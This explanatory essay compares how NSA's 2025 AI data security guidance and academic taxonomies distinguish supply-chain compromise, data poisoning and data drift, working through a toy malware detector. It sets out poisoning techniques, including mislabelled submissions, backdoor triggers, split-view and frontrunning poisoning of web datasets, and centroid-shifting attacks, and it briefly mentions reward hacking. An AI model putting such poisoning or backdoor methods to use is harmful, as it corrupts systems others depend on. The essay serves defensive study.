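# How AI security guidance separates supply-chain compromise, data poisoning and data drift

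## What are supply-chain compromise, data poisoning and data drift?

Supply-chain compromise, data poisoning and data drift are three ways an AI system can go wrong because of what it takes in. A supply-chain compromise harms the system through a component or service it relies on. In data poisoning, someone deliberately modifies the data a model learns from to change the model's behaviour. Data drift is a change over time in the statistical properties of the data a working system receives, compared with its training data. The plainest statement of this division is in *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet from the US National Security Agency and five partner bodies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

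A division like this is a taxonomy, a fixed set of names that lets people use the same word for the same event and look up the same defences. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), presents its taxonomy as a common language because the communities that work on AI security use noticeably different terms.

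### How a model gets its rule from data

A machine-learning model gets its rules from examples rather than from a programmer. For example, a company might run a malware detector, a program that decides whether a file is harmful. The company has no large malware collection of its own, so it buys a feed of files labeled "malicious" or "harmless" from an outside provider. Every month it downloads the latest files and retrains the detector.

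Training works as follows. The company turns each file into a set of numbers x (its size, say, or the system functions it calls) and writes the label as y, with 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless. The model is a formula f with adjustable numbers θ, its parameters, and f(x; θ) is its verdict on the file x. A loss function L gives a penalty for each verdict that disagrees with the label. Training then searches for the θ that makes the average penalty over all n files as small as possible:

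minimise over θ: (1/n) × [ L(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ) ]

Nothing in this expression refers to whether the labels are true. The procedure fits whatever labels it receives.

As a simplified example, suppose the detector counts the suspicious system calls in each file and flags every file whose count reaches some threshold. The feed supplies four harmless files with counts of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four malicious ones with counts of 7, 8, 9 and 10. A threshold of 7 sorts all eight correctly. Now someone adds four more malicious files, two with a count of 7 and two with a count of 8, all labelled harmless. Measured against the labels, a threshold of 7 now makes four errors, a threshold of 8 makes three, and a threshold of 9 makes two, the fewest possible. Training therefore moves the threshold to 9, and the detector then passes malware with a count of 7 or 8 as harmless. This happens without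 any change to the detector's code or any fault in the training procedure.

Real detectors weigh many features at once, but they depend on their data in the same way. NSA and its partners also conclude that an attacker who controls the data controls the model's decisions, because the model learns how to make them from that data.

Testing may not reveal the problem. Developers commonly split their data into training, validation and test sets, a division also used in the *Data* part of the Australian Government's technical standard. If the company draws all three sets from the same feed, the test set will contain false labels too. On a test set with the same mixture of files, the corrupted threshold of 9 would score better than the correct threshold of 7.

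### The six stages of an AI system's life

It helps to have names for the points at which such a change can enter. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the institute released in January 2023 for voluntary use and is now revising, provides the usual ones. The current text, NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, adapts a scheme of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and has six stages. For the malware detector they look like this:

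- Plan and design: the company sets out what the detector is for, what it assumes and what it requires, and picks a feed.
- Collect and process data: it downloads the files and labels, cleans them and documents what the dataset contains.
- Build and use model: it chooses a type of model and trains it.
- Verify and validate: testers, ideally not the people who built the model, check whether it works.
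- Deploy and use: the company pilots the detector, checks that it runs alongside older systems and puts it into service.
- Operate and monitor: operators assess its output regularly, track errors and incidents, and recalibrate it when necessary.

The stages in the list repeat because the company retrains its detector every month, returning from operation to data collection each time. A detector that has worked well for a year can therefore learn a bad rule in its thirteenth month. For this reason, NSA and its partners call for fresh verification and validation whenever new data or user feedback enters the model, and for the same security standards for those data as for the original training data.

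Vassilev and colleagues use a coarser division for attacks on predictive models such as this one. In their training stage, an algorithm fits the model to data. In their deployment stage, the finished model makes predictions on new, unlabeled files. These two stages are enough to separate poisoning, which they place in training, from evasion, in which an attacker disguises an individual file so that the unaltered model misclassifies it.

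### One clean case of each

The AI supply chain is all the data, models, software, hardware and services that an AI system takes from others. The data supply chain is the part through which people collect, curate, store and pass on data. Suppose the feed provider also distributes a software package that fetches and unpacks each month's files. Intruders break into the provider's download server and replace the package with a version that contains their own code. The company installs the update as usual, and the intruders' code now runs on the machines that train the detector.

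This is a supply-chain compromise. The harm came in through a supplier the company trusted, so the company's own defences may have been sound. Every file and label in the feed may still be correct. The intruders' next step is a separate matter. They might copy the company's confidential data without touching the detector, or they might alter the detector's parameters directly. The latter would be model poisoning, the deliberate modification of a model's parameters rather than its data. Vassilev and colleagues note that model poisoning is common in supply-chain attacks, where a supplier of model technology may add malicious code to the model.

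Data poisoning can happen even when the server is intact, for example if the provider accepts samples from outside contributors. An attacker who writes malware can then submit several variants labeled "harmless" without breaking into any system. The provider misses the false labels and includes the files in the next monthly release. The company trains on them, and the threshold moves, as in the toy example. In Vassilev and colleagues' definition of data poisoning, an adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples.

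The case has precedents. By their account, researchers first discovered poisoning attacks against security tools, beginning in 2006 with a system that generated signatures for computer worms and in 2008 with email spam filters, and have since shown such attacks on malware classifiers.

Some poisoning attacks aim to make a model useless for everybody. Targeted attacks aim to cause errors on a few chosen files while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour mostly unchanged. A third kind plants a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, the attacker might put a particular string of bytes into many files labelled harmless, so that the model learns to treat the string as a sign of harmlessness, and later add the string to real malware. Poisoning does not always require false labels. In what Vassilev and colleagues call clean-label attacks,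 the attacker has no control over the labels and manipulates only the content of the samples.

Data drift can occur without anyone tampering with the company's data. Suppose the server is secure and every label is correct, but a new family of malware begins to circulate. It uses ordinary tools already on the victim's computer, so a typical sample makes only two suspicious system calls, and a detector with a threshold of 7 lets it through. The threshold was right for the training files and has not changed, but the files now reaching the detector come from a different statistical distribution.

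NSA (2025) gives a nearly identical example of drift, in which the machine-learning layer of an anti-virus product does not recognise a new type of malware. The agency and its partners describe the resulting loss of performance as natural and expected, and they recommend updating models regularly with current data. The company retrains every month for this reason, but retraining also allows someone to poison the detector through the feed after its first training. A detector that never took in new data would avoid that risk but become less accurate as malware changed.

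### Unaltered data and true data

Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures recur throughout guidance on data security. A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length string that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone changes even one character of the file, the string changes, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file that gives the same string. A digital signature also links the data to the provider, who signs them with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those data.

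Either tool could have exposed the tampered package. The company could have compared the hash of the file it downloaded with the hash the provider had published and found that they differed. If the provider published the hash on the same server as the package, the intruders could have replaced both. A signature check would still have exposed the tampering, as long as the provider kept its secret key where the intruders could not reach it.

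Neither tool protects against the mislabelled files. The provider accepted the attacker's submissions before it calculated the hash and signed the monthly release, so the signed release includes the false labels. The company checks the signature and correctly finds it valid, because it received exactly what the provider sent.

Data have integrity when nobody has altered them without authority, which is different from being accurate, or true. NSA and its partners take their definition of integrity from the US intelligence community's lexicon, which also includes trust based on the data's provenance (the record of where they came from and what people did to them) and consistency with other data. For data in transit, the definition narrows to verifiable freedom from unexpected change. NIST, following an international standard, defines accuracy as the closeness of results to "the true values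 or the values accepted as being true". The inclusion of accepted values matters for malware because a file's label is a verdict from an analyst or another program and can be wrong.

Provenance records have the same limit. NSA and its partners recommend content credentials, which are cryptographically secured records of a media file's origin and edits, but they also quote the caveat that consumers cannot determine from this metadata alone whether the content is "true". Even a flawless record can trace a file to a source that was mistaken or lying.

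The three cases differ in these two properties. The tampered package lacks integrity, whether or not the labels are accurate. The mislabelled files have integrity, because nobody altered them between the provider and the company, but they lack accuracy. When the new malware family appears, the training data still have both properties, since each file is as the provider sent it and each label is true, but the collection as a whole no longer resembles the files that the detector has to classify.

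### Three names for different kinds of thing

Each of the cases was built to fit one category, but a single event can meet more than one definition because the definitions describe different things. "Supply-chain compromise" refers to the path by which harm arrived. "Data poisoning" is defined by intention. If a careless analyst at the provider had put the same four false labels on the same four files, the threshold would still have moved to 9, but the event would have been an error rather than an attack. NIST's list of risks peculiar to AI includes both intentional and unintentional changes during training, which may fundamentally alter a system's performance. "Data drift" is a statistical change, which a company can measure without knowing who caused it or how it arrived.

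A single event can fit all three terms, because supply-chain compromise describes a route, data poisoning an intention and data drift a statistical change. The attacker who submitted mislabelled malware poisoned the training data, and because the poisoned data reached the company through a feed it had bought, the attack was also a supply-chain compromise. The drift caused by the new malware family may also have been deliberate. If the malware's writers studied the detector and cut their programs down to two suspicious calls to evade it, they changed the statistics of the incoming files on purpose. This is hostile drift, but it isn't poisoning, because they haven't modified anything the model learns from. It could become poisoning if they later sent those files to the feed labelled "harmless".

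## How does the 2025 joint guidance divide the risks across the lifecycle?

Six government bodies published *AI Data Security* on 22 May 2025: the US National Security Agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI systems in their daily work, especially the US defence industry, owners of national security systems, federal civilian agencies, and owners and operators of critical infrastructure. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, an article promoting a February 2027 conference, cites it on the importance of data to the AI supply chain.

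### Advice rather than law

No organisation has to follow the sheet. CISA's notice of publication, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encourages readers to review the sheet and put its recommendations into practice, and NSA's press release (2025) uses much the same wording. CISA can issue orders, and its *Cybersecurity Directives* lists those that certain federal civilian agencies must obey, but even these do not bind national security systems, whose owners are among the sheet's main readers. The sheet's advice is provided "as is", without warranties.

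A post in the Open Legal Blog Archive (2025) suggests that the sheet, though advisory, sets minimum security standards that may matter in later US litigation and in drafting contracts. This is one commentator's prediction, and the post cites no court that has applied the sheet in this way. Congress has ordered firmer rules for defence contractors. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* explains that the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year directs the Department of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and to write that framework into its rules for contractors. The statute's list of risks, quoted by the law firm Freshfields, includes "data poisoning risks" under supply chains, next to counterfeit parts, whereas NSA and its partners put data poisoning and supply chains under separate headings.

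The sheet builds on NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the same six bodies wrote with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* is for organisations that run AI systems developed by others. It recommends that they examine the list of a model's data sources where they can get one, keep a catalogue of trusted sources to protect against poisoning and backdoors, and consider setting conditions for third-party data in their contracts. It groups this advice by task: securing the environment, protecting the system, then operating and maintaining it. The division into supply chain, malicious modification and drift came a year later, in the 2025 sheet.

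NSA and its partners also changed how they treated drift. In 2024, they told operators to watch for data drift because it could be a sign that someone had compromised the model. In 2025, they called the loss of performance from drift natural and expected, and treated an attack as the alternative explanation.

### Which risks belong to which stage

In the 2025 sheet, NSA and its partners take over NIST's six lifecycle stages and mark the risks that apply to each one:

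| Lifecycle stage | Data supply chain | Maliciously modified data | Data drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan and design | Yes | – | – |
| 2. Collect and process data | Yes | Yes | – |
| 3. Build and use model | Yes | Yes | – |
| 4. Verify and validate | Yes | Yes | – |
| 5. Deploy and use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Operate and monitor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The guidance doesn't explain the table, but most of it follows from when the company acquires data and deploys a model. While the company in the malware example is planning its detector, it has no data for anyone to modify and no model whose inputs could drift. It does choose its feed then, and a bad choice exposes every later stage. Once it starts collecting data, someone could alter its files and labels. Drift can occur only after the company deploys the detector, because drift is a difference between the training data and the data the detector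 receives in use.

The guidance lists malicious modification as a risk in stages 5 and 6 too, while Vassilev and colleagues place poisoning in training. The two positions agree for any system that, like the detector, keeps retraining after deployment. At stage 4, an attacker may target the test files, because altering them can hide a fault that testers would otherwise have found.

A company can use the lifecycle stage to rule out some explanations early on, but not once the system is in service. If the detector begins to miss malware in its thirteenth month, the system is in stage 6, where all three risks apply.

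### Ten practices for every stage

Before they turn to the separate risks, NSA and its partners recommend ten general practices. Organisations should take data from reliable sources and record their provenance in a signed ledger that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. They should check hashes to confirm that data have not changed in storage or transit, sign each original dataset and every revision, and process data on trusted infrastructure. They should also classify data by sensitivity and restrict access accordingly, encrypt them, and keep them on certified storage devices. Finally, they should erase old drives securely, keep reassessing the risks, and use privacy-preserving techniques such as replacing personal details with realistic substitutes.

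The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine rightly observes in its summary, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems*, that these practices are not specific to AI. Most of them keep data secret or guard against unauthorised changes. Only the first directly addresses the accuracy of the data, and none is aimed at live inputs that have drifted from the training data, though a risk assessment could cover such drift.

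### The data supply chain

The sheet's supply-chain advice is for the curators and collectors who compile datasets and for data consumers. NSA and its partners define data consumers as technical staff who build or operate AI systems with data they did not produce or annotate. The engineers at the malware company are data consumers. The data they take from others may be inaccurate, by mistake or through malice, and the inaccuracy can pass to new models when developers build on one that learned from bad data.

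The agencies recommend checking a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before ingesting it, and signing it on ingestion. Engineers should then store it in a database that preserves every earlier version, so even a cropped or flipped image becomes a new entry. Before each training run, they should check the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database.

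When an organisation takes in a finished foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt) instead of a dataset, the agencies want the model's developers to give assurances about their sources and to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. Such a certificate does not rule out compromise that the signer has not detected. In the malware example, the feed provider could have signed one honestly, because it accepted the attacker's false labels without noticing.

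The rest of the supply-chain advice covers datasets gathered from large parts of the web. NSA and its partners divide these datasets into three kinds and, for two of them, describe attacks from a 2023 paper by Carlini and colleagues.

*Curated datasets*, such as LAION-2B and COYO-700M, are lists that point to material on other people's websites. Some of those web domains expire, and whoever buys one controls what later users of the list download from it. This is called split-view poisoning because the user receives something different from what the curator saw. Hashes work well against it. If the curator publishes a hash of each item when listing it, the user can check each download against its hash and discard anything that differs. The agencies also want curators to download the material again periodically and remove or flag anything that has changed.

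*Collected datasets* are copies of sites that the public writes, such as Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker who knows when the next snapshot is due makes a false edit shortly beforehand, so that it enters the permanent copy before other editors correct it. Hashing the snapshot doesn't prevent this, because the snapshot already contains the false edit. The agencies suggest that sites take snapshots of pages in random order or freeze edits long enough for review. Either method means that a false edit has to go uncorrected for longer to enter the snapshot. The agencies acknowledge that both methods depend on reviewers who can recognise a malicious edit, and that some edits look valid to a human reader but still affect a model.

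*Crawled datasets* come from software that collects pages with little or no curation, so they have no trusted reviewer and no original version to hash. The agencies recommend relying on agreement between sources. For example, a developer might accept a caption for an image only if the pair appears on many different websites, which would force an attacker to poison many sites instead of one. This rule also throws out accurate captions that appear only once. The agencies advise organisations without the resources to check crawled datasets not to use them until there is a better way to establish trust.

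NSA and its partners decline to prescribe an exact method for filtering data at web scale, even for well-resourced developers. They call this filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

### Maliciously modified data

NSA and its partners list five risks under this heading.

*Adversarial machine learning threats* are deliberate attempts to deceive or disrupt an AI system. The agencies name three: data poisoning; adversarial examples, which are subtly altered inputs that a model misclassifies; and model inversion, in which an attacker studies a model's outputs to infer details of its training data. They recommend countering poisoning with software that detects statistically unusual data points before training, and with regular filtering of the data. They also suggest combining several different models and using their consensus, because the poisoned data may reach only some of them. Anonymising sensitive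 data limits what an attacker could learn about the people it describes.

*Bad data statements* are faulty descriptions of a dataset. A data statement records details such as how and why people collected the data, and without it a developer may misinterpret the data. The agencies advise checking these descriptions for completeness and consistency before training, and filling gaps from trusted reference material.

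*Statistical bias* is a systematic distortion, unlike random error, which averages out. If the malware feed came mostly from office computers, the detector might do badly on phones even if every label was correct. For this risk, the agencies recommend regular audits of the training data, samples that represent the whole subject, and training, development and evaluation sets that don't overlap.

*Data poisoning via inaccurate information* is the intentional insertion of false or misleading material into a training set. The agencies suggest removing such material, checking where it came from, and outnumbering it with good data. In the earlier toy example, four falsely labelled files moved the threshold from 7 to 9. Suppose the company then adds eight correctly labelled malicious files, two at each of the counts 7, 8, 9 and 10. A threshold of 7 still makes four errors, but a threshold of 8 now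 makes five and a threshold of 9 makes six, so training no longer selects 9.

This works only if the extra data are clean. NSA and its partners mention augmentation, which adds slightly varied copies of existing samples. If the company tripled its whole collection this way without knowing which files were false, it would also triple the attacker's files. The errors would then be twelve for a threshold of 7, nine for 8 and six for 9, so the attacker would still win. The agencies also note that adding data cannot help a model that has already finished training.

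*Data duplications* are unintended exact or near-exact repetitions of the same item. Suppose a harmless backup tool makes seven suspicious calls. If the feed adds it once to the eight original files, thresholds of 7 and 8 each make one error. If the feed adds it twice, a threshold of 7 makes two errors and a threshold of 8 still makes one. Training then selects 8, and the detector misses real malware with a count of 7, even though every label is true and nobody intended any harm. The remedy is to search for duplicates, including near-duplicates that differ only in formatting or abbreviation.

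### Data drift

NSA and its partners give three examples of what causes drift. One is data unlike anything in the model's training data, such as the new type of malware in the previous section. Another is a change in the upstream data pipeline, the steps that prepare data before they reach the model, such as switching a measurement from miles to kilometres. A model trained to estimate delivery times from distances in miles would then receive a ten-mile journey as 16 and give an estimate that is far too long.

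Their remaining example is a change in how inputs relate to outputs. After a merger, employees may begin opening files that belonged to the other company, and a security system may mistake this for an intrusion. That access pattern was a good sign of an intrusion before the merger but no longer is. Specialists often call this concept drift, to distinguish it from a change in the inputs alone.

The agencies advise operators to monitor the model's inputs and outputs, compare the distributions of new data and training data, and retrain regularly on current data. They also recommend correcting errors and inconsistencies in the data (data cleansing), which would be the natural way to fix the mix-up over kilometres. How often to check depends on the use. In healthcare, they want operators to detect drift before it affects patients.

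### Contents that do not fit their labels

Several of the five risks under "maliciously modified data" do not literally fit that name, because they do not require malice or do not change data. Statistical bias and duplicate records can occur by accident. Metadata may be missing because someone forgot to record it, though NSA and its partners add that an attacker could tamper with it. Model inversion is malicious, but the attacker extracts information from a model without changing the data. Keeping the data accurate and unaltered would not prevent this loss of confidentiality.

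The supply-chain heading is loose in a different way, because it covers accidental errors by third parties, which are not attacks in the usual sense, and insiders who tamper with data after the organisation has received it. If an employee of the malware company changed labels in its own database, the agencies' relevant advice would be in the supply-chain section, although no supplier had done anything wrong. The intruders who replaced the feed provider's download software did compromise the supply chain, but their attack fits poorly under a heading about data. Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* reports on separate guidance that covers software, hardware and outside services.

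These placements make more sense if "data supply chain" means every place data pass through, including the organisation's own storage. NSA and its partners describe all data used in developing, testing and operating an AI system as part of the AI supply chain. A category this broad applies to all six stages almost by definition and can hardly exclude poisoning. The agencies themselves put split-view and frontrunning poisoning in this category, and they end their discussion of web-scale data by writing that developers must address poisoning "from a supply chain perspective". They treat the supply chain as the place where poisoning enters, and use "maliciously modified data" for the data that result.

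The boundary of drift is also unclear. If a supplier switches its data from miles to kilometres without warning, the harm comes through a component the customer relied on, so the event is as much a supply-chain problem as drift. The classification also depends on timing. If a family of malware was already common when the company first collected its data but was missing from the feed, the sample was unrepresentative. The agencies would treat that as statistical bias and therefore place it under "maliciously modified data", even though nobody modified anything. If the same family appears a month after deployment, they would call it drift, although the detector makes the same mistakes in both cases.

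### Headings or classes?

Four law firms summarised the sheet for their clients, and two of them moved or reinterpreted its contents. Davis Wright Tremaine presents the three headings as categories of threat and treats statistical bias as something that attackers introduce. Alston & Bird's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* (2025) moves split-view and frontrunning poisoning from the supply chain to maliciously modified data. The other two keep the original arrangement. Bird & Bird's *AI Data Security in the Spotlight* leaves model inversion under poisoned data and describes metadata checks as a way to prevent errors, without mentioning attackers. A&O Shearman's *US, Australian, New Zealand and UK cybersecurity agencies publish guidance* (2025) calls the three headings "areas". Both changes make the contents fit the label "maliciously modified" better, though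 four client notes are a small sample.

A more charitable reading is that the agencies never meant the headings as exclusive classes. They call them "areas" of risk, and in their table two or three can apply to the same stage. They begin the section on malicious modification by warning that unintentional errors and duplications can also affect security, so they knew that the label was too narrow. The grouping is a practical way to organise advice, and the mismatches do little to weaken the sheet as a manual. An engineer who searches a training set for poisoned files is well placed to look for duplicates and unrepresentative samples at the same time, and has little reason to consult three separate chapters.

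This defence works for the supply chain and poisoning, where an organisation can follow both sets of advice at once. It is weaker for poisoning and drift, because NSA and its partners say it is "crucial to distinguish" the two. Their rule of thumb is that slow change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack. An operator who follows that advice has to treat the headings as separate classes. The agencies' own example of miles and kilometres is a hard case for this rule, since every distance changes overnight although nobody has attacked the system.

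## What criteria separate the three categories?

To tell poisoning from drift, an operator needs a criterion, a question about the event whose answer differs between the two. Published classifications of AI attacks and failures offer five: at what stage of the system's life the event occurred, whether anyone intended it, whether anyone broke an access rule, how the harm got in, and which object it changed. These classifications were not designed to define supply-chain compromise, data poisoning and data drift as a set, so each criterion needs to be tested on the malware detector.

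### Influence over training

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gives the earliest of these classifications. It describes attacks along three axes, using the example of a program that learns to detect intrusions on a computer network. The first axis, influence, separates causative attacks, which alter training through the training data, from exploratory attacks, which leave training alone. The second, specificity, ranges from attacks on one chosen input to attacks on any input that will serve. The third is the kind of security violation. An integrity attack gets intrusions classified as normal, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable.

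The same group kept these axes in a longer paper, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010). Their term "exploratory" covers more than probing, which means sending trial files to a detector to see which ones get through. It also covers attacks without any queries, since an attacker who already knows enough about the training data and the algorithm may find a file that the detector misses without testing it first. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) applies the scheme to a detector of malicious PDF files, where a causative attack may manipulate both training and testing data and an exploratory attack may manipulate only the testing data.

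In 2010 the group also modeled the influence axis as a game. The defender chooses a learning procedure H, which produces a detector f = H(X) from training files X drawn from a distribution P_T. Once deployed, the detector classifies files from a distribution P_E, and the defender is penalized for each error. In the exploratory game the attacker controls only how P_E is produced, while in the causative game the attacker also influences P_T.

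Many learning methods assume that P_T and P_E are the same distribution, which statisticians call stationarity. Real data often violate this assumption, as Barreno and colleagues point out, and attackers can easily violate it by changing either distribution. The attacker who submits falsely labelled malware changes P_T, while the malware writers who cut their programs down to two suspicious calls change P_E. Drift is a difference that develops between P_T and P_E while the detector is in use, whether or not an attacker causes it.

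One attacker can cause both data poisoning and drift. The 2010 survey includes a "red herring" attack that Newsome and colleagues devised against Polygraph, a program that learns signatures for viruses that keep changing their form. The attacker adds a meaningless feature to all the malicious samples that the defender will train on, so Polygraph learns a signature that requires the feature. The attacker then sends viruses without it. The malicious training samples are real malware with true labels, but this is still poisoning because the attacker planted the feature to make Polygraph learn a false signature. The attack also causes drift, because when the feature disappears from the incoming files, their distribution (P_E) no longer matches the training distribution (P_T).

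The influence axis therefore separates poisoning from evasion cleanly, but it was built for attacks. Both games include an attacker, so the scheme does not cover drift that nobody causes. It also does not cover the supply chain, because the games do not describe how the attacker reached the data.

### Intent

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists attacks and accidents in one catalogue. The authors, from Microsoft and Harvard, wanted engineers, incident responders, lawyers and policymakers to share a vocabulary, and they revised the catalogue after consulting 23 outside partners. They report that Microsoft then gave all its machine-learning engineers a threat model to work through before deployment.

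Their main division is by intent. An intentional failure has an active adversary who tries to subvert the system for her own ends. In an unintentional failure the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". They list eleven intentional failures, and for each they answer whether the attacker violates the traditional technological notion of access or authorisation:

| Intentional failure | What the attacker does | Breach of access? |
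|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Alters a query to get the desired response | No |
| Poisoning | Contaminates the training phase | No |
| Model inversion | Recovers private features behind the model through careful queries | No |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a given record was in the training data | No |
| Model stealing | Rebuilds the model from its answers | No |
| Reprogramming | Makes the system do a task its makers never meant it for | No |
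| Physical adversarial example | Brings a deceptive input into the physical world, such as printed eyewear that fools face recognition | No |
| Malicious provider recovering data | Queries a customer's model to recover the customer's training data | Yes |
| Attack on the supply chain | Compromises a model that others download for use | Yes |
| Backdoor by a provider | Delivers a model with hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off | Yes |
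| Exploiting software dependencies | Uses an ordinary software flaw, such as a buffer overflow | Yes |

The first two of the six unintended failures affect systems trained by reward. In reward hacking, the system earns its stated reward without doing what the designers wanted, and with side effects, it damages its surroundings while pursuing its goal. In distributional shift, a system cannot adapt to an environment unlike the one in which developers tested it. Natural adversarial examples are inputs that nobody has tampered with but the model still gets wrong. Common corruptions are disturbances such as fog, noise or tilting. The last failure is incomplete testing under realistic conditions.

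The example of distributional shift comes from a simulation in which researchers trained two agents to reach a goal without touching lava. Both learned to do this, but they failed to avoid the lava after the researchers moved it slightly. Nothing in this experiment changes gradually or during use, so distributional shift is broader than drift, in which the mismatch with training conditions arises after deployment.

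Sorting by intent correctly puts the tampered package and the falsely labelled malware on one list and the new malware family on the other, but less clear cases are harder to place. A careless analyst at the feed provider who mislabels malware can do the same damage as the attacker, but is not an adversary. None of the six unintended failures covers wrong training labels either, so the mistake fits neither list.

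Hostile drift is also hard to classify by intent. If malware writers cut their programs to two suspicious calls to evade the detector, Siva Kumar and colleagues would presumably count a perturbation attack. If other writers produce identical programs without having heard of the detector, the change counts as distributional shift. The company receives the same files in both cases and may never find out who wrote them or why. Intent cannot separate poisoning from a supply-chain attack either, since both are on their list of intentional failures.

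### Breach of access

The last column of the table does separate them. Poisoning gets a "No" because the attacker needs no special privileges. The example given is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations, so anyone with an account could corrupt it. The supply-chain attack gets a "Yes". The example is a public collection of models for Caffe, a software framework for neural networks. An attacker puts malicious code into a popular model, and a developer downloads it. Researchers had found one model in the collection whose hash did not match the one its creators gave, and 22 with no hash to check.

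Siva Kumar and colleagues are more cautious in their detailed notes than in the plain "Yes". They say that injecting code into a repository feels like a technological violation but may not map well onto existing law. They leave open whether US anti-hacking law covers the attacker, whether the repository breached a duty of care, and whether the developer is now liable to customers. When a malicious provider recovers a customer's data, they think whether there is any access problem depends on the contract.

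Their supply-chain entry is also about models. A dataset is a harder test. Suppose the malware company downloads its monthly feed with its own password under a paid contract, and the release contains false labels. The download itself breaks no rule. Whether anybody broke one depends on how the labels got into the feed:

- An outsider submitted the files through the provider's open contribution page. Nobody bypassed any control.
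- An intruder broke into the provider's database and edited the labels. There was a breach at the provider and none at the company.
- An analyst at the provider, whose job included editing labels, falsified them. The analyst misused access that the provider had granted.

All three events are data poisoning, and all three harm the company through a supplier. The intruder's edit involved a breach, but the outsider's submission compromised the supply chain without one. Split-view poisoning through an expired web domain also compromises the supply chain without a breach.

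A "No" in the table means that poisoning does not require a breach, though some poisoners may commit one. The "Yes" for supply-chain compromise holds for the narrow event the paper describes, tampering with a model in a repository. It fails only as a general rule about everything that arrives from suppliers, but readers would need to use it that way to tell the three categories apart.

Attackers also differ in how much access they have. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) grades an attacker's power over data from weak to strong: reading it, injecting new items, modifying existing ones, and corrupting it logically. Poisoning needs little of this access. In the earlier toy example, the attacker only injected files. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite a medical case in which researchers added malicious samples at a rate of 8% to data for a model that sets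 doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients. Kearns and Li proved that if a learner may err on at most a share ε of new cases, an attacker who controls a share ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples can in general prevent it from succeeding. For a permitted error rate of 5%, that share is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%.

Asking whether anyone broke an access rule does little to distinguish drift from poisoning, because the answer is "No" for both. Drift happens when the world changes, which doesn't break any access rule.

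### Cause and timing

The MIT AI Risk Repository tries to combine several criteria. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected risks from existing frameworks and coded each by its cause. The current version of the paper, from March 2026, covers 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, and the project's own web page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, gives matching figures and the same three causal factors:

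- Entity: a human, an AI system, or other.
- Intent: intentional, unintentional, or other.
- Timing: before deployment, after deployment, or other.

Every risk gets exactly one value for each factor. A falsely labelled submission to the malware feed would presumably be coded as human, intentional and pre-deployment, a combination that covers only 2% of the risks in the database. Supply-chain compromise and drift are harder to place, as the coders' own examples show. The coders put a sentence about threats from the complex toolchain behind language models under "other" for entity, because either humans or AI systems might exploit it. They put a phrase about resilience to "adversarial attacks and distribution shift" under "other" for timing.

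Drift fits more easily into the 2016 taxonomy by Yampolskiy than into the scheme Slattery and colleagues developed from it. Yampolskiy's external causes of danger were people acting on purpose, people making mistakes, and the environment. A new malware family that nobody aimed at the detector fits reasonably well under "environment", but the final scheme has no such value. In the paper, "other" under entity means an interaction between humans and AI, or a cause that is ambiguous or unspecified. The web page's looser wording, "some other reason", could cover changes in the world.

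Their idea of intent also differs from the one in the Microsoft and Harvard catalogue. They count a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, even if nobody means harm. Suppose the feed provider dismisses half of its checkers to save money and expects more wrong labels as a result. The wrong labels are intentional under this definition, but not under the one Siva Kumar and colleagues use, because there is no adversary. Two organisations that both record "intent" could therefore classify the same event differently.

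Timing, which seems the most objective of the three factors, depends on the model staying unchanged after deployment. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that developers now retrain and update models in continuing cycles. When the malware company downloads its thirteenth monthly release, the detector has been in service for a year, so it is correct to say both that the download comes after deployment and that it comes before deployment of the version that will learn from those files.

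Barreno and colleagues had worked through an extreme version of this problem in 2006. Their simplified detector accepts as normal anything within a fixed radius of the average of its past data, and it retrains on whatever it has accepted. An attacker wants it to accept a point that lies outside the radius. Each round, the attacker places points at the very edge of the accepted region, on the side towards the target. The detector accepts them, the average moves, and the edge moves with it. If the detector started with N ordinary points and the attacker supplies all the later ones, shifting the centre by D radii takes at least

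N × (e^D − 1)

attack points. With 1,000 ordinary points, one radius costs at least 1,719 attack points and two radii cost at least 6,390. Each of these points is live input on the day it arrives and training data afterwards. The incoming data have moved away from the original training data, which is drift, and someone has moved them in order to change what the model learns, which is poisoning. Barreno and colleagues themselves list drift among the side effects by which a defender might notice an attack.

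So timing can rule out drift before deployment, but it cannot separate the three categories once a system that retrains is in service.

### Route of entry and object changed

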